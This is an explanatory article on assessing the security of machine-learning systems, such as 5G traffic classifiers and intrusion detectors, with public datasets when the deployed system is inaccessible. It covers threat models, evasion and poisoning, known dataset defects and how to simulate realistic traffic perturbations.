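# Assessing the security of machine-learning systems with public data when the production system is out of reach

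## Why security research on machine learning often lacks the real system

Machine-learning (ML) systems are computer programs that learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Organisations use them to filter spam, detect malware and network intrusions, recognise road signs and, increasingly, manage infrastructure. People with something to gain can attack these systems by feeding them misleading data. Adversarial machine learning is the research field that studies how such attacks work and how to resist them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), a survey, calls the share of research on real-world systems "minuscule". Most researchers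 instead test a stand-in, which is any dataset, model or environment that takes the place of the target system, the deployed system whose security is in question.

Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks are an example. In *Wild Networks*, Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) set out to test how an attacker could mislead the ML components that operators were expected to build into 5G, for instance to divide bandwidth among phones, sensors and cars. No ML-powered equipment was available for research. "Standalone" 5G, which does not rely on older 4G equipment, had only just begun to roll out, and several telecoms companies confirmed in interviews that non-disclosure agreements covered the systems. Attacking a live network would have been unethical. The team also decided against recording private data in its own laboratory and defeating a model there, because researchers who make both the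 data and the attack may unintentionally produce data that suit the attack. Instead, they rebuilt 5G functions from public datasets that other researchers had already vetted, and attacked those. Their results would apply directly only to these reconstructions, and they would have to argue that the results extended to the operators' networks.

### A classifier of network flows

One of the functions they rebuilt involves every part of such an assessment. A 5G operator can split its network into "slices" with different shares of the resources. To choose a slice for a subscriber's traffic, the operator may want to separate active communication, such as a person browsing the web, from passive communication, such as a phone checking for updates. The operator's equipment captures the packets each device sends and condenses every exchange between two addresses into a network flow, a short record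 of the exchange's duration, ports, and packet and byte counts.

Those numbers are the features. The model is the trained program that receives the features and returns a label, active or passive. Apruzzese and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The processing pipeline is everything around the model: the equipment that captures packets and computes flows, and the software that turns labels into slicing decisions.

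Write $x$ for the captured packets, $F_x$ for the features computed from them and $M(F_x)$ for the model's label, and suppose the label is correct. An attacker who makes a change $\epsilon$ to her traffic has produced an adversarial example if

$$M(F_{x+\epsilon}) \neq M(F_x)$$

while the true answer stays the same. A subscriber might add junk bytes to her packets, which raises the byte count in the flow record. If the model now labels her web browsing as passive, the model is wrong, because she is still browsing.

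This is evasion, an attack on the inputs of a trained model. Poisoning is an attack on the data a model learns from. The flow classifier is open to poisoning because traffic habits change and the operator has to retrain it on fresh recordings. Padded flows recorded last month can end up in the next version's training data.

A claim that an attack works means little without a description of the attacker. A threat model provides this by stating her goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Suppose an attacker targets the flow classifier to degrade the service and so cost the operator money. She knows that operators sort flows, and can guess that packet and byte counts matter. She controls her own phone and can make it send more or longer packets, but the network assigns her IP address and she has no access to its equipment. Her strategy is therefore to pad her traffic without knowing whether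 the attack works, because she cannot see the label the classifier assigns.

Of these four elements, knowledge has a standard notation. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, write what there is to know about a classifier as

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

that is, the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of it. A black-box attacker knows none of it exactly and can at most send inputs and observe the answers. She is never wholly ignorant, though. Someone who attacks a malware detector knows what sort of files it learned from, and has to know roughly what it looks at, or her changes will have no effect. Biggio and Roli mark such approximations with a hat and write her knowledge as $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$. The same expression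 describes a researcher without access to the target system. She too has similar data, plausible features and a model of her own.

### Why test before an attack happens

An operator could wait for attacks and repair whatever breaks. Biggio and Roli call this reactive security and use spam to illustrate its drawback. Defenders learned of each new trick from mail that spammers had already sent. When filters learned the words typical of spam, spammers misspelled those words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the message into an attached image, where filters that analysed text could not detect it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in pictures, so spammers covered the images with random noise to defeat that software. Defenders then turned to classifiers that examined the visual features of the image.

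Biggio and Roli recommend a proactive approach in which, before the system goes into service, the designer identifies the relevant threats, simulates the corresponding attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the cycle.

Ordinary accuracy testing cannot replace security testing. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) explain why in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014. Standard methods such as cross-validation measure how well a classifier does on a held-out part of the collected data. That predicts future performance only if future data follow the same distribution as the collected data. In their notation, the training distribution $p_{tr}$ and the distribution in operation $p_{ts}$ must both equal $p_{\mathcal{D}}$, the distribution of the collected data. An attacker changes $p_{ts}$ deliberately, and past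 data do not reveal how. They propose a what-if analysis in which the evaluator assumes a particular attacker, alters the test data as that attacker would, and measures performance again. They expect the arms race to continue, but more slowly, because the attacker will need more time and skill for each new step.

Both papers advise the system's designer, who has the training data and the finished model. Apruzzese and colleagues adopted the advice as outsiders who had neither, and most of the difficulties of testing with public data arise from this lack of access.

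Security research by outsiders is worth doing partly because designers, though better placed to do it, have often not done it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a study by a team at Microsoft, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their ML systems. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure those systems at the time (the paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 of 28). Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said that it "looks futuristic". The interviews are six years old, so they are weak evidence about practice today. But 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, where ML security should, if anything, have been better than elsewhere.

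### What keeps the system out of reach

Sometimes the system does not exist yet. This was largely true of ML in standalone 5G in 2022, when many of the functions were still proposals in research papers. A researcher then has to guess what operators will build. Apruzzese and colleagues chose the methods with the best published performance, arguing that operators are most likely to deploy those. Nobody can check whether such a guess is right until the equipment arrives.

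In other cases the system is running but its owner keeps it closed. Gmail's malware scanning is a partial example. It compares an attachment with the signatures of known malware, uses several programs to identify the file type, and then sends the file to a scanner for that type. Google has published one of the file-type programs, a model called Magika, but not the pipeline around it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) suspected that Gmail was running the published version, and confirmed this by sending samples through Gmail and comparing the behaviour. They had Gmail's permission in advance, and they worked with people at Gmail to test attacks on the whole pipeline. All of them listed Google or Google DeepMind as their affiliation. A university group could also have downloaded Magika, but it would have needed Google's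 cooperation to do the tests on Gmail.

Finally, anyone can buy an antivirus program, a phone with a built-in model or a car that reads road signs, but only the maker can inspect how the system works. The buyer can try a finished attack on her own copy, which the 5G researchers could not do, but she still does not know why it worked or failed. Carlini (2021), in slides that urge researchers to attack real systems, says such work would have to cope with little or no opportunity to query the classifier and with an unknown model, feature extraction and image-processing pipeline.

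The law can also hinder security research, whether the system is a closed service or a product on sale. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) examines how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, applies to people who test ML systems, and argues that security would improve in the long run if courts read the act narrowly. To reduce secrecy without relying on the courts, Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that makers of ML systems open "transparency centers" for ML services and for models inside devices. Kaspersky and Huawei have run such centers, which are secure facilities where visitors can inspect the source code of the companies' products. This would help researchers study products and closed services, but not systems that nobody has built.

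### From the stand-in to the target

Whatever the obstacle, the researcher argues that an attack that worked on a stand-in would also work on the target system, because the two are alike in the respects that matter. Her experiment shows only that the attack worked on the stand-in, and readers easily forget that the conclusion also depends on the resemblance. TechTarget's *5G networks vulnerable to adversarial ML attacks*, a news report on the Liechtenstein study, reported that in five of six lab experiments "the network was taken down". The experiments did not involve a network. The team had trained prototypes on public datasets and measured how attacks changed their performance. Apruzzese and colleagues write in the paper that the deployed network will behave differently, because operators train on private data and may add proprietary processing steps. They still maintain that real networks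 are in danger, and they cite operators who told them in interviews that the attacks were feasible. The operators' expert opinion has some value because they know their own equipment, but it is not a measurement.

The claim of resemblance is really four claims, about the data, the model, the surrounding pipeline and the attacker. For the flow classifier they look like this:

| Link | What the researcher has | What the target system has | What can break |
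|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public recordings of traffic from some other network | Private traffic from the operator's own subscribers | The operator's traffic differs in its devices and habits, or has changed since the recording |
| Model | A random forest that she trained herself | An unknown model with unknown training data | An attack that misleads one model leaves the other unaffected |
| Pipeline | A flow-export tool of her choice, and a label read directly from the model | Another export tool, perhaps extra filters, and a slicing function with other inputs | The change disappears before it reaches the model, or the wrong label has no effect on the service |
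| Attacker | A hypothetical person with stated knowledge and means | Whoever actually attacks | Real attackers lack the assumed access, or find something easier |

A break in any of these links can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. For example, someone who tests a model alone will not see how the rest of the pipeline changes the effect of its errors. In 5G, the slicing function combines the model's label with information about other devices and the state of the network, so a wrong label may not change anything subscribers notice. In Gmail, a wrong answer from Magika can send a malicious file to a scanner that specialises in something else, in which case a small error matters a great deal. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, while in practice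 the models form part of larger pipelines.

Unlike the other links, the attacker can be unrealistic even when a researcher has the operator's data, model and pipeline. Much of the literature assumes an attacker who can compute gradients, which show how to alter an input so that the model's error grows fastest. Computing them normally requires access to the model's internals. NIST's taxonomy describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have, but attackers can lack even that access. In the 5G case, the classifier's output may be visible only inside the operator's network. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection systems, which are designed so that outsiders cannot query them, and whose features depend on one another, so an attacker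 cannot set each one freely. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue from real-world evidence that attackers get past ML systems with simple tactics. Nasr and colleagues accept this as the general pattern but present Gmail as an exception, because fooling its file-type model is easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner.

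## Choosing a public dataset that can represent operational data

A researcher who cannot record data in the target system has to start from data that somebody else has published. Apruzzese and colleagues accept a public dataset for a 5G assessment only if it meets four criteria:

- The research community has validated it, by which they mean that its makers used state-of-the-art methods.
- It contains the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each item.
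- It fits the task that the ML component performs in 5G.
- It lets a researcher create realistic adversarial examples.

None of these four criteria requires the data to resemble the operator's own. The omission is understandable because an outsider could not check the resemblance, but a dataset can meet all four and still misrepresent the target system.

Insisting on validated data guards against the bias of home-made recordings, but validation is a weak test of quality. CICIDS2017 is a five-day laboratory recording of ordinary traffic and attacks, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity published for research on network intrusion detection systems (NIDS). Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen report in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* that the institute designed it to have all the properties researchers had come to expect of such data, including valid traffic, correct labels,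 varied attacks and good documentation. They nevertheless found that more than a quarter of its flows were meaningless artefacts.

By then the dataset was already popular, but widespread use is poor evidence that anyone has checked the data. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) counted 3,264 citations for the paper that introduced it and its 2018 successor. They also reviewed 38 papers that relied on these or five similar datasets and, with a few exceptions, found no sign that the authors had examined the raw traffic.

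Requiring ground truth excludes most traffic from live networks, because nobody knows for certain what each connection was doing. In a laboratory, the dataset's makers know which machine attacked which, and they often label by address and time, so that every flow between attacker and victim during an attack counts as malicious. This method easily produces wrong labels. In TON IoT, a dataset of attacks on connected devices, Flood and colleagues found that 55% of the functioning flows in the denial-of-service class were DNS requests, which are ordinary look-ups of internet names. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) also points to a lack of reproducible labelling methods. Some tasks avoid the problem. For example, one of the 5G functions predicts a phone's next channel-quality report from the last 30, and the next report is the correct answer.

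### Why processed feature tables do not suffice

Public network datasets often include both the captured packets and a table with one row of features per flow. Many researchers use only the table. Apruzzese and colleagues instead worked from the packets for their flow classifier, because they needed to know how an attacker's action would change the features.

If an attacker pads her traffic with junk bytes, a researcher with only the table can raise the byte count but has to guess how the other values in the row change. When the 5G team changed the packets and recomputed the flows, the durations also changed, some packets ended up in other flows, and the contacted servers responded slightly differently. These effects would be hard to reproduce correctly by editing a table.

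Packets also help when the operator's pipeline is unknown. Different export tools can compute different values for the same feature from the same traffic, as *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) warns, and an outsider does not know which tool the operator uses. With the packets, she can run several tools and check whether her result holds. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) does this with CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, another intrusion dataset, both of which come with packet captures and enough documentation to label the recomputed flows. Packets also let other researchers find and repair mistakes, which is how Engelen and colleagues produced a corrected CICIDS2017.

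The distinction matters less when the model receives the measurements directly. Each item in the radio-signal dataset that the 5G team used is a series of 128 pairs of physical measurements, and the model uses those 256 numbers as its features.

### Adapting a dataset made for another purpose

Few papers on ML for 5G release their data, so Apruzzese and colleagues looked for older datasets that they could adapt by removing samples or features. For the classifier that separates active from passive communication, they chose CTU-13, a set of 13 traffic captures published in 2014 for research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Using its documentation, they could also separate active traffic from background traffic, which served as the passive class. They extracted flows from the packets by the documented procedure, labelled them active or background, and trained a separate random forest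 on each capture.

The forests reached an accuracy of 0.99 but an F1 score of only 0.81 on active connections. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged connections that are active, and recall, the share of active connections that the model flags. Most of CTU-13 is background traffic, so a model can miss many active connections and still have high accuracy.

Reuse of this kind weakens the claim that the community has validated the data. Other researchers had used CTU-13 to detect botnets, but Apruzzese and colleagues believe they were the first to attack classifiers built on its distinction between active and background traffic, so the labels had received little scrutiny in that role. Flood and colleagues later found operating-system updates in CTU-13 labelled as malicious adware. This error matters little in botnet research but more in network slicing, where an update check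 is a typical example of the passive communication that the classifier should learn to recognise. Whether the error affected the 5G experiment depends on how the team mapped the old labels onto the new ones. Because the team worked from packets, they may have avoided some errors in the published table, which includes several hundred nonexistent flows for one capture.

The captures are older than 5G, so none of their traffic came from 5G subscribers, and relabelling cannot change that.

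RML2016.10a was easier to adapt. It contains 220,000 simulated radio signals, and a model has to recognise which of 11 modulation schemes (ways of encoding information in a radio wave) each signal uses. The team kept only the digital schemes to make the data comply with 5G. This removes signals that the operator's model would not have to recognise, but it does not add features of 5G signals that the 2016 simulation lacked. It also changes the difficulty of the task, because the model has fewer schemes to choose from, so accuracy on the reduced set is not comparable with accuracy on the original.

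Even a real, recent dataset built for the right network may still need selection. For another function, the team used channel-quality reports from a major Irish mobile operator and dropped recordings without the relevant measurement. For phones at rest, they used recordings made during downloads, because the quality reported during video streaming never changed. For phones in moving cars, they used streaming, because downloads were so irregular that the model never performed acceptably. Wanting a working model before attacking it is reasonable, but an operator would also have to serve people who download files in cars, and the experiment does not show how the component would behave for them.

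### What synthetic data can represent

Simulated data come already labelled and expose nobody's private traffic. They work best where a known rule produces the correct answer. PA-mMIMO, another dataset in the 5G study, has 335,000 simulated samples, each with the positions of 20 devices around four base stations and the transmission power each device should receive. The simulation can compute the right power for any set of positions, but its makers had to assume where subscribers stand and how they move, so the positions are only as realistic as those assumptions.

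Network traffic depends heavily on behaviour, and the scripts that dataset makers run in their laboratories tend to repeat themselves. In CICIDS2017, every denial-of-service attack targets the same default web page under the same network conditions. Flood and colleagues found that, as a result, the total size of the server's replies was within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of those attack flows, and no ordinary traffic had that value. When they generated their own traffic with one of the attack tools, using 60 combinations of page size and bandwidth, their measure of near-identical flows fell from 0.98 to 0.62, where 1 is the worst score. So part of the repetition comes from the makers' choices, and a more careful simulation could avoid it.

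Ordinary traffic is harder to fix because its variety comes from people and equipment that nobody has listed. Laboratory networks can also be less reliable than real ones. Retransmitted packets usually make up at most about 3% of traffic, but they make up over 15% in CICIDS2017 and over 34% in Bot-IoT, another of the seven datasets. Comparing the datasets directly with live traffic would show such differences. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) proposes criteria for such a comparison, but it found that researchers had rarely evaluated the datasets at all.

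### Documented defects in intrusion-detection data

CICIDS2017 is the best-studied case. The institute used its own tool, CICFlowMeter, to turn packets into flows. The tool ended a flow at the first packet with a FIN flag, which tells the other side that the sender has finished. But a TCP connection closes only after both sides have sent a FIN, so the tool cut the end off many connections and recorded the leftover packets as separate flows with the same label as the rest of the connection. These fragments, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", make up 25.9% of the dataset.

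Labelling by address and time caused further errors. Many flows in the attack classes were failed or empty connections in which the attacker never sent any data. Engelen and colleagues gave these an "attempted" label and counted them as benign when they trained a random forest on the corrected data. For some classes the difference was large:

| Attack class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
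|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after, because a few large classes dominate it. The scores for cross-site scripting and SQL injection mean little because they are based on a handful of test flows. The botnet result is more informative. The botnet's controller had refused two out of three connections, and the original classifier had learned to recognise refused connections instead of botnet traffic.

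Counting failed attempts as benign is debatable. It makes sense for a detector that classifies each flow in isolation, but an operator may well want an alarm when someone tries and fails. Relabelling cannot fix one error in the DoS Hulk attack. The tool should have kept the server's connections open, but it sent requests to close them, so the attack was ineffective.

The 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, has errors of its own. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the re-examination to both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* and released their labelling and benchmarking code as *CNS2022 Code*. The detector paper *NetSentry* (2022) found that two of the 2018 attack classes contained only packets that open or reset a connection, and replaced one of them with 4,050 newly recorded flows. According to Flood and colleagues, the dataset's makers labelled entire stages of the attack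 in the "infiltration" class as benign.

Higher scores on corrected data are not very convincing evidence for the correction by themselves, though Engelen and colleagues take them as support. Flood and colleagues repeated an experiment with LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks, and matched its accuracy of 0.997 on CICIDS2017 with a random forest that used three simple features. After they removed failed connections, the forest made no mistakes. A perfect score can mean that the data have become clean, or that the task was trivial and noise had concealed this. The features used by Engelen and colleagues' model are better evidence. After the correction, the model recognised the slow HTTP attack by the time between packets, as a human analyst would.

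To see how common such problems are, Flood and colleagues examined more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets. They looked for six "design smells": too little variety, features that give the answer away for irrelevant reasons, unclear ground truth, attacks that collapsed because of a configuration mistake, variety that comes only from network faults, and wrong labels. They found dubious practices in all seven datasets. For the features that give the answer away, they trained a random forest on one feature at a time and kept the best result,

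$$\mathrm{HDF}_C = \max_i F_1(F_i)$$

where $C$ is the attack class and $F_i$ a single feature. In CICIDS2017, eight of the twelve classes large enough to measure scored at least 0.98. A real attack may have one obvious symptom, so a high score is only a warning, but the authors saw few connections between the winning features and how the attacks work.

These shortcuts can invalidate a test of adversarial examples. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live value separate attacks from ordinary traffic with 98% accuracy. The time-to-live value is a counter in each packet whose starting value varies with the operating system. Flood and colleagues changed those features to benign-looking values and evaded every model they tried, without any knowledge of the models. A gradient-based attack from the literature had succeeded 79% of the time when transferred between neural networks and 17%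 of the time against decision trees. The simpler attack did better because of the laboratory's configuration, so its success would not be evidence about an operator whose network was set up differently. Shortcuts can also make a model look more robust than it is, if the model relies on an artefact that the attacker cannot influence, such as the size of one particular web page.

*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) goes further and states that the six flaws correlate strongly with poor generalisation in operational environments. The claim is plausible, but Flood and colleagues experimented on the datasets and did not measure performance in an operational network.

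### How often the mistakes reach published research

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the previous decade of leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Several of the pitfalls begin with the dataset. Sampling bias means that the data do not represent the true distribution, and label inaccuracy means that the ground-truth labels are wrong or unstable. Data snooping means training with information that would not be available in practice, for instance by training a model on later data and testing it on earlier data. Spurious correlations are shortcuts like those in UNSW-NB15.

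Arp and colleagues found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers they reviewed. That is probably an underestimate, since they say such correlations often go unnoticed. In Flood and colleagues' narrower sample, 28 of the 38 papers showed no sign that the authors had considered whether a feature revealed the correct label.

Careful studies disagree about which algorithm is best. The narrative review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) cites one comparison in which random forests reached 99.9% accuracy and neural networks 98%, and two others in which different kinds of neural network came first. Le attributes the disagreement to differences in evaluation design, which can shift accuracy by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

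### Checking a dataset before attacking a model

A researcher should begin with what others have already found. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (2024) describes a maintained catalogue of 48 datasets. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists repaired versions of datasets, including two of CICIDS2017 made with different tools. The researcher should then state exactly which version she used and how many items of each class it contained. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts in papers on CICIDS2017 and found that no two were the same, so the papers' results were not strictly comparable.

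The next step is to check the labels. Nobody can read millions of flows, so Flood and colleagues check a sample. They group the flows of a class that have nearly the same destination port and the same number of bytes in each direction, pick one flow from each group at random, and find it in the packet capture. They then check whether the flow does what its label says, whether it came from the attacker or went to the victim, and whether the attack ran to completion. If one group holds more than a quarter of the class, the class has poor variety.

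How to handle the bad flows is less obvious. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) takes a corrected CICIDS2017 and removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This leaves only 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with about 159,000 in Engelen and colleagues' own corrected version. Removing duplicates is right if the aim is to test generalisation, because a random split would otherwise put copies of the same flow in both training and test data. But Arp and colleagues warn against deleting items with uncertain labels from the test data, since the deployed system will face unclear cases too. A researcher could report results with and without the doubtful items, which would at least show how much the results depend on them.

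A trivial baseline takes little effort, so there is little reason to skip it. If a forest trained on one feature does as well as the full model, the assessor should find out why before she attacks anything. For the flow classifier, a high score from packet counts alone might reflect real differences between browsing and update checks, while a high score from the time-to-live value would more likely reflect differences between the machines in the capture.

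Identifiers should be removed from the data before training. Engelen and colleagues remove the flow number, both IP addresses, the source port and the timestamp, and consider it debatable whether to remove the destination port. Some identifiers are harder to spot. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* reports that researchers believe certain features in HIKARI2021, a newer dataset, act as record numbers.

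Flood and colleagues show how much a timestamp can affect results. They tested CADE, a method for detecting unfamiliar attacks, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where each attack took place within a short period. Without the timestamp, CADE's F1 score for the infiltration class fell from 0.9999 to 0.0537. On a corrected version of the data, still without the timestamp, that score was 0.9964, but the score for one password-guessing attack dropped to zero. They describe performance as severely degraded in every setting except the original, but the reported scores support this for only some of the attacks. Labels and identifiers interact, so each correction is worth testing separately. Timestamps can be legitimate features where traffic follows a daily or weekly pattern.

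The last check is to use more than one dataset. Flood and colleagues advise against training and testing on the same attack class from the same dataset, because the test data then often consists of more flows from the same attack. Packet captures help again here, because the researcher can run them all through one export tool to get matching features. If a model trained on one public network fails on another, there is little reason to think the model represents the operator's network. If only one network is available, the researcher can at least separate the data by time. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* suggests MAWIFlow, a benchmark with samples from 2011 to 2021, for this purpose.

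All these comparisons are between public datasets, but an operator willing to help could allow a comparison with its own data without releasing it. *SPATA* (Vitorino, Maia and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing each feature's range into bins one standard deviation wide, centred on the mean, and publishing only the bin numbers, with finer bins inside each bin where necessary. An outsider could compare these patterns with those of a public dataset. But the bins adjust to each dataset's own mean and spread, so if the operator's flows were all ten times as large as the public ones, the bin numbers would be identical. The method also starts from a feature table, so it cannot replace the packets the outsider needs to simulate an attack.

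## Turning recorded data into attacks a real adversary could carry out

A public dataset records past activity on some network. The hosts in CTU-13, the botnet captures used for the flow classifier, were not padding their traffic to mislead a 5G operator. To test the classifier against a subscriber who does pad traffic for this purpose, a researcher has to work out what the recording would have looked like if that subscriber had been on the network.

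### Where the change enters

Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish attacks by the point at which the attacker's change $\epsilon$ enters. A feature-space perturbation alters the numbers that the model receives:

$$M(F_x + \epsilon) \neq M(F_x)$$

A problem-space perturbation alters the process that produces the data, for instance by making a phone send longer packets:

$$M(F_{x+\epsilon}) \neq M(F_x)$$

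The formulas differ only in where $\epsilon$ is added, but the attacks require very different access. An attacker can add $\epsilon$ to $x$ with only her own phone, but to add it to $F_x$ she has to get into the operator's equipment after it has computed the features.

With a public dataset, a feature-space perturbation takes a few lines of code, but a problem-space perturbation is impossible because the phones and servers stopped producing that data when the recording ended. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore imitate one with a raw-data perturbation. The researcher edits the captured packets to match what the attacker's actions would have produced, then runs the usual feature extraction. If the edit is accurate, the result is $F_{x+\epsilon}$.

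Finding the feature values that best mislead the model and then building traffic to match them usually fails. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The function $\varphi$, which turns a real object into features, is hard to reverse, a difficulty they call the inverse feature-mapping problem. Several programs can have the same features, and some combinations of features belong to no program. An attacker can use gradients to see which pixels of an image to alter, but she usually cannot use them to see how to alter a program, so she has to change the program, compute its features and check whether they moved in the right direction. Her changes also affect features she did not mean to touch, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

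### When an edit to raw data is valid

An edited packet capture can be just as unrealistic as an edited feature table. Apruzzese and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Capability.** The attacker in the threat model must be able to cause the change, which rules out edits to a subscriber's IP address.
- **Integrity.** Values that depend on the changed values have to change too. A longer packet needs a new checksum. In another of their tests, the team altered the signal strength that a phone reports and also had to alter the reported signal quality, because the two are linked.
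- **Constraints of the generating process.** The result has to stay within the limits of whatever produces the data. Their example is that a TCP packet carries between 0 and 1,500 bytes of payload. On ordinary Ethernet the upper limit is nearer 1,460, because the headers share the 1,500 bytes.

If an edit breaks the capability condition, the experiment tests a stronger attacker than the one stated. If the edit breaks any of the other conditions, the operator's equipment would probably reject the data before they reached the model.

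The conditions do not specify how large the change should be, which Apruzzese and colleagues call its intensity. Researchers working on images typically look for the smallest change that works. A subscriber has no reason to minimise padding as long as she can afford it, and she could not find the minimum without the classifier's output. The team therefore tried a range of intensities. For the flow classifier, they appended between 0 and 300 random bytes to every packet that the attacker's devices sent. In other tests, they raised a measurement by 0.1 to 10 times its standard deviation.

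### What the attacker knows and what she changes

An attacker may not know every feature the model uses, and she may change more features than she intended. Apruzzese and colleagues keep track of this with four sets:

| Set | Meaning | Flow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | All features the model uses | 13 fields of the flow record |
| $\mathcal{F}$ | Features the attacker knows about | Addresses, ports, duration, packets, bytes |
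| $\overline{\mathcal{F}}$ | Features she changes deliberately | Packets, bytes |
| $\overline{F}$ | Features that actually change | The above, plus duration, source bytes and destination bytes |

By definition, $\overline{F}$ includes the deliberate changes, but the team's list for the flow classifier gives only the side effects. The attacker thinks of "bytes" in general, while the flow record also counts the bytes in each direction. $\overline{F}$ can also include features outside $\mathcal{F}$, which the attacker changes without knowing that the model uses them.

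The distinction matters to an operator who wants to protect the model by removing the attacked features. If the operator removes only the total packet and byte counts, the padding still affects the duration and the bytes in each direction.

### Padding one flow

To see how these side effects arise, suppose a phone loads a web page and sends ten packets, each with 60 bytes of headers. Six of them carry no data, three are 400 bytes long in total, and one is 1,440 bytes long. The server replies with 12 packets totaling 15,000 bytes, and the exchange lasts 1.60 seconds.

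The attacker now adds 200 bytes of junk to each of the four packets that carry data. Three of them grow to 600 bytes. The fourth would grow to 1,640, but the network allows only 1,500 bytes per packet, so the phone sends the remaining 140 in an additional packet, which is 200 bytes long with its headers. The server acknowledges it with a 60-byte packet, and the exchange takes 0.02 seconds longer.

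| Field | Original | Naive edit of the table | Recomputed from padded packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| Total packets | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Source bytes | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,860 |
| Destination bytes | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,060 |
| Total bytes | 18,000 | 18,800 | 18,920 |

The naive edit adds 800 bytes to the total and changes nothing else. This makes the record inconsistent, because the source and destination bytes still add up to 18,000. Raising the source bytes to 3,800 would fix the sums, but the record would still lack two packets, 120 bytes of headers and the extra time. These omissions can change the result, because the decision trees in a random forest compare features with fixed thresholds. If a tree splits at 23 packets, the edited record and the realistic one go down different branches.

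Recomputing the flow from the packets makes its totals match them, but the export tool can only count packets that are in the capture, so the researcher has to add the extra packet, the acknowledgement and the delay herself. Apruzzese and colleagues made sure that TCP handshakes took place and that checksums were correct, and they discarded any inconsistent packets. Discarding packets can also introduce errors. If padding makes a packet too long and the researcher deletes it, she also deletes data that a real phone would have split across two packets.

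### The six steps of an assessment

The framework of Apruzzese and colleagues starts from a dataset $X$, a description of the model $M$ and a description of the raw-data perturbation. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. She applies the perturbation to a chosen part of $X$, which gives the adversarial raw data $A$.
2. She extracts features from $X$ and $A$ in the same way, which gives $F_X$ and $F_A$.
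3. She splits $F_X$ into a training set $T$ and a validation set $V$.
4. She trains $M$ on $T$.
5. She measures the baseline performance of $M$ on $V$.
6. She attacks $M$ with $F_A$.

In the last step, she tests evasion by running the trained model on $F_A$ and measuring its performance. To test poisoning, she retrains the model with $F_A$ in the training data and measures its performance on $V$ again. In the flow experiment, the evasion test measured the effect on the attacker's own traffic, and the poisoning test measured the effect on the whole network.

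In that experiment, six hosts in CTU-13 represented the attacker's devices. To simulate poisoning, the team replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of those hosts' training flows with padded versions, which made up 1% to 5% of all the training data. They labelled the padded flows by the same documented procedure as the originals, so the poisoned data had misleading features but correct labels. An operator that labelled new traffic with its existing classifier might also mislabel the padded flows, which could increase the damage.

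Because the researcher chooses what to perturb before she splits the data, $A$ may include padded versions of flows on which the model was trained. If the model has partly memorised those flows, the attack can look weaker than it is. For evasion, it is safer to perturb only flows from $V$. She should also compare the result with the model's performance on the same flows before padding, because the attacker's devices may already have been easier or harder to classify than the rest of the network.

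To test a defence, she repeats the steps with a hardened model $\hat{M}$. Nobody wants a defence that stops a rare attack but makes the model useless the rest of the time, so Apruzzese and colleagues also compare the two models on $V$ without an attack:

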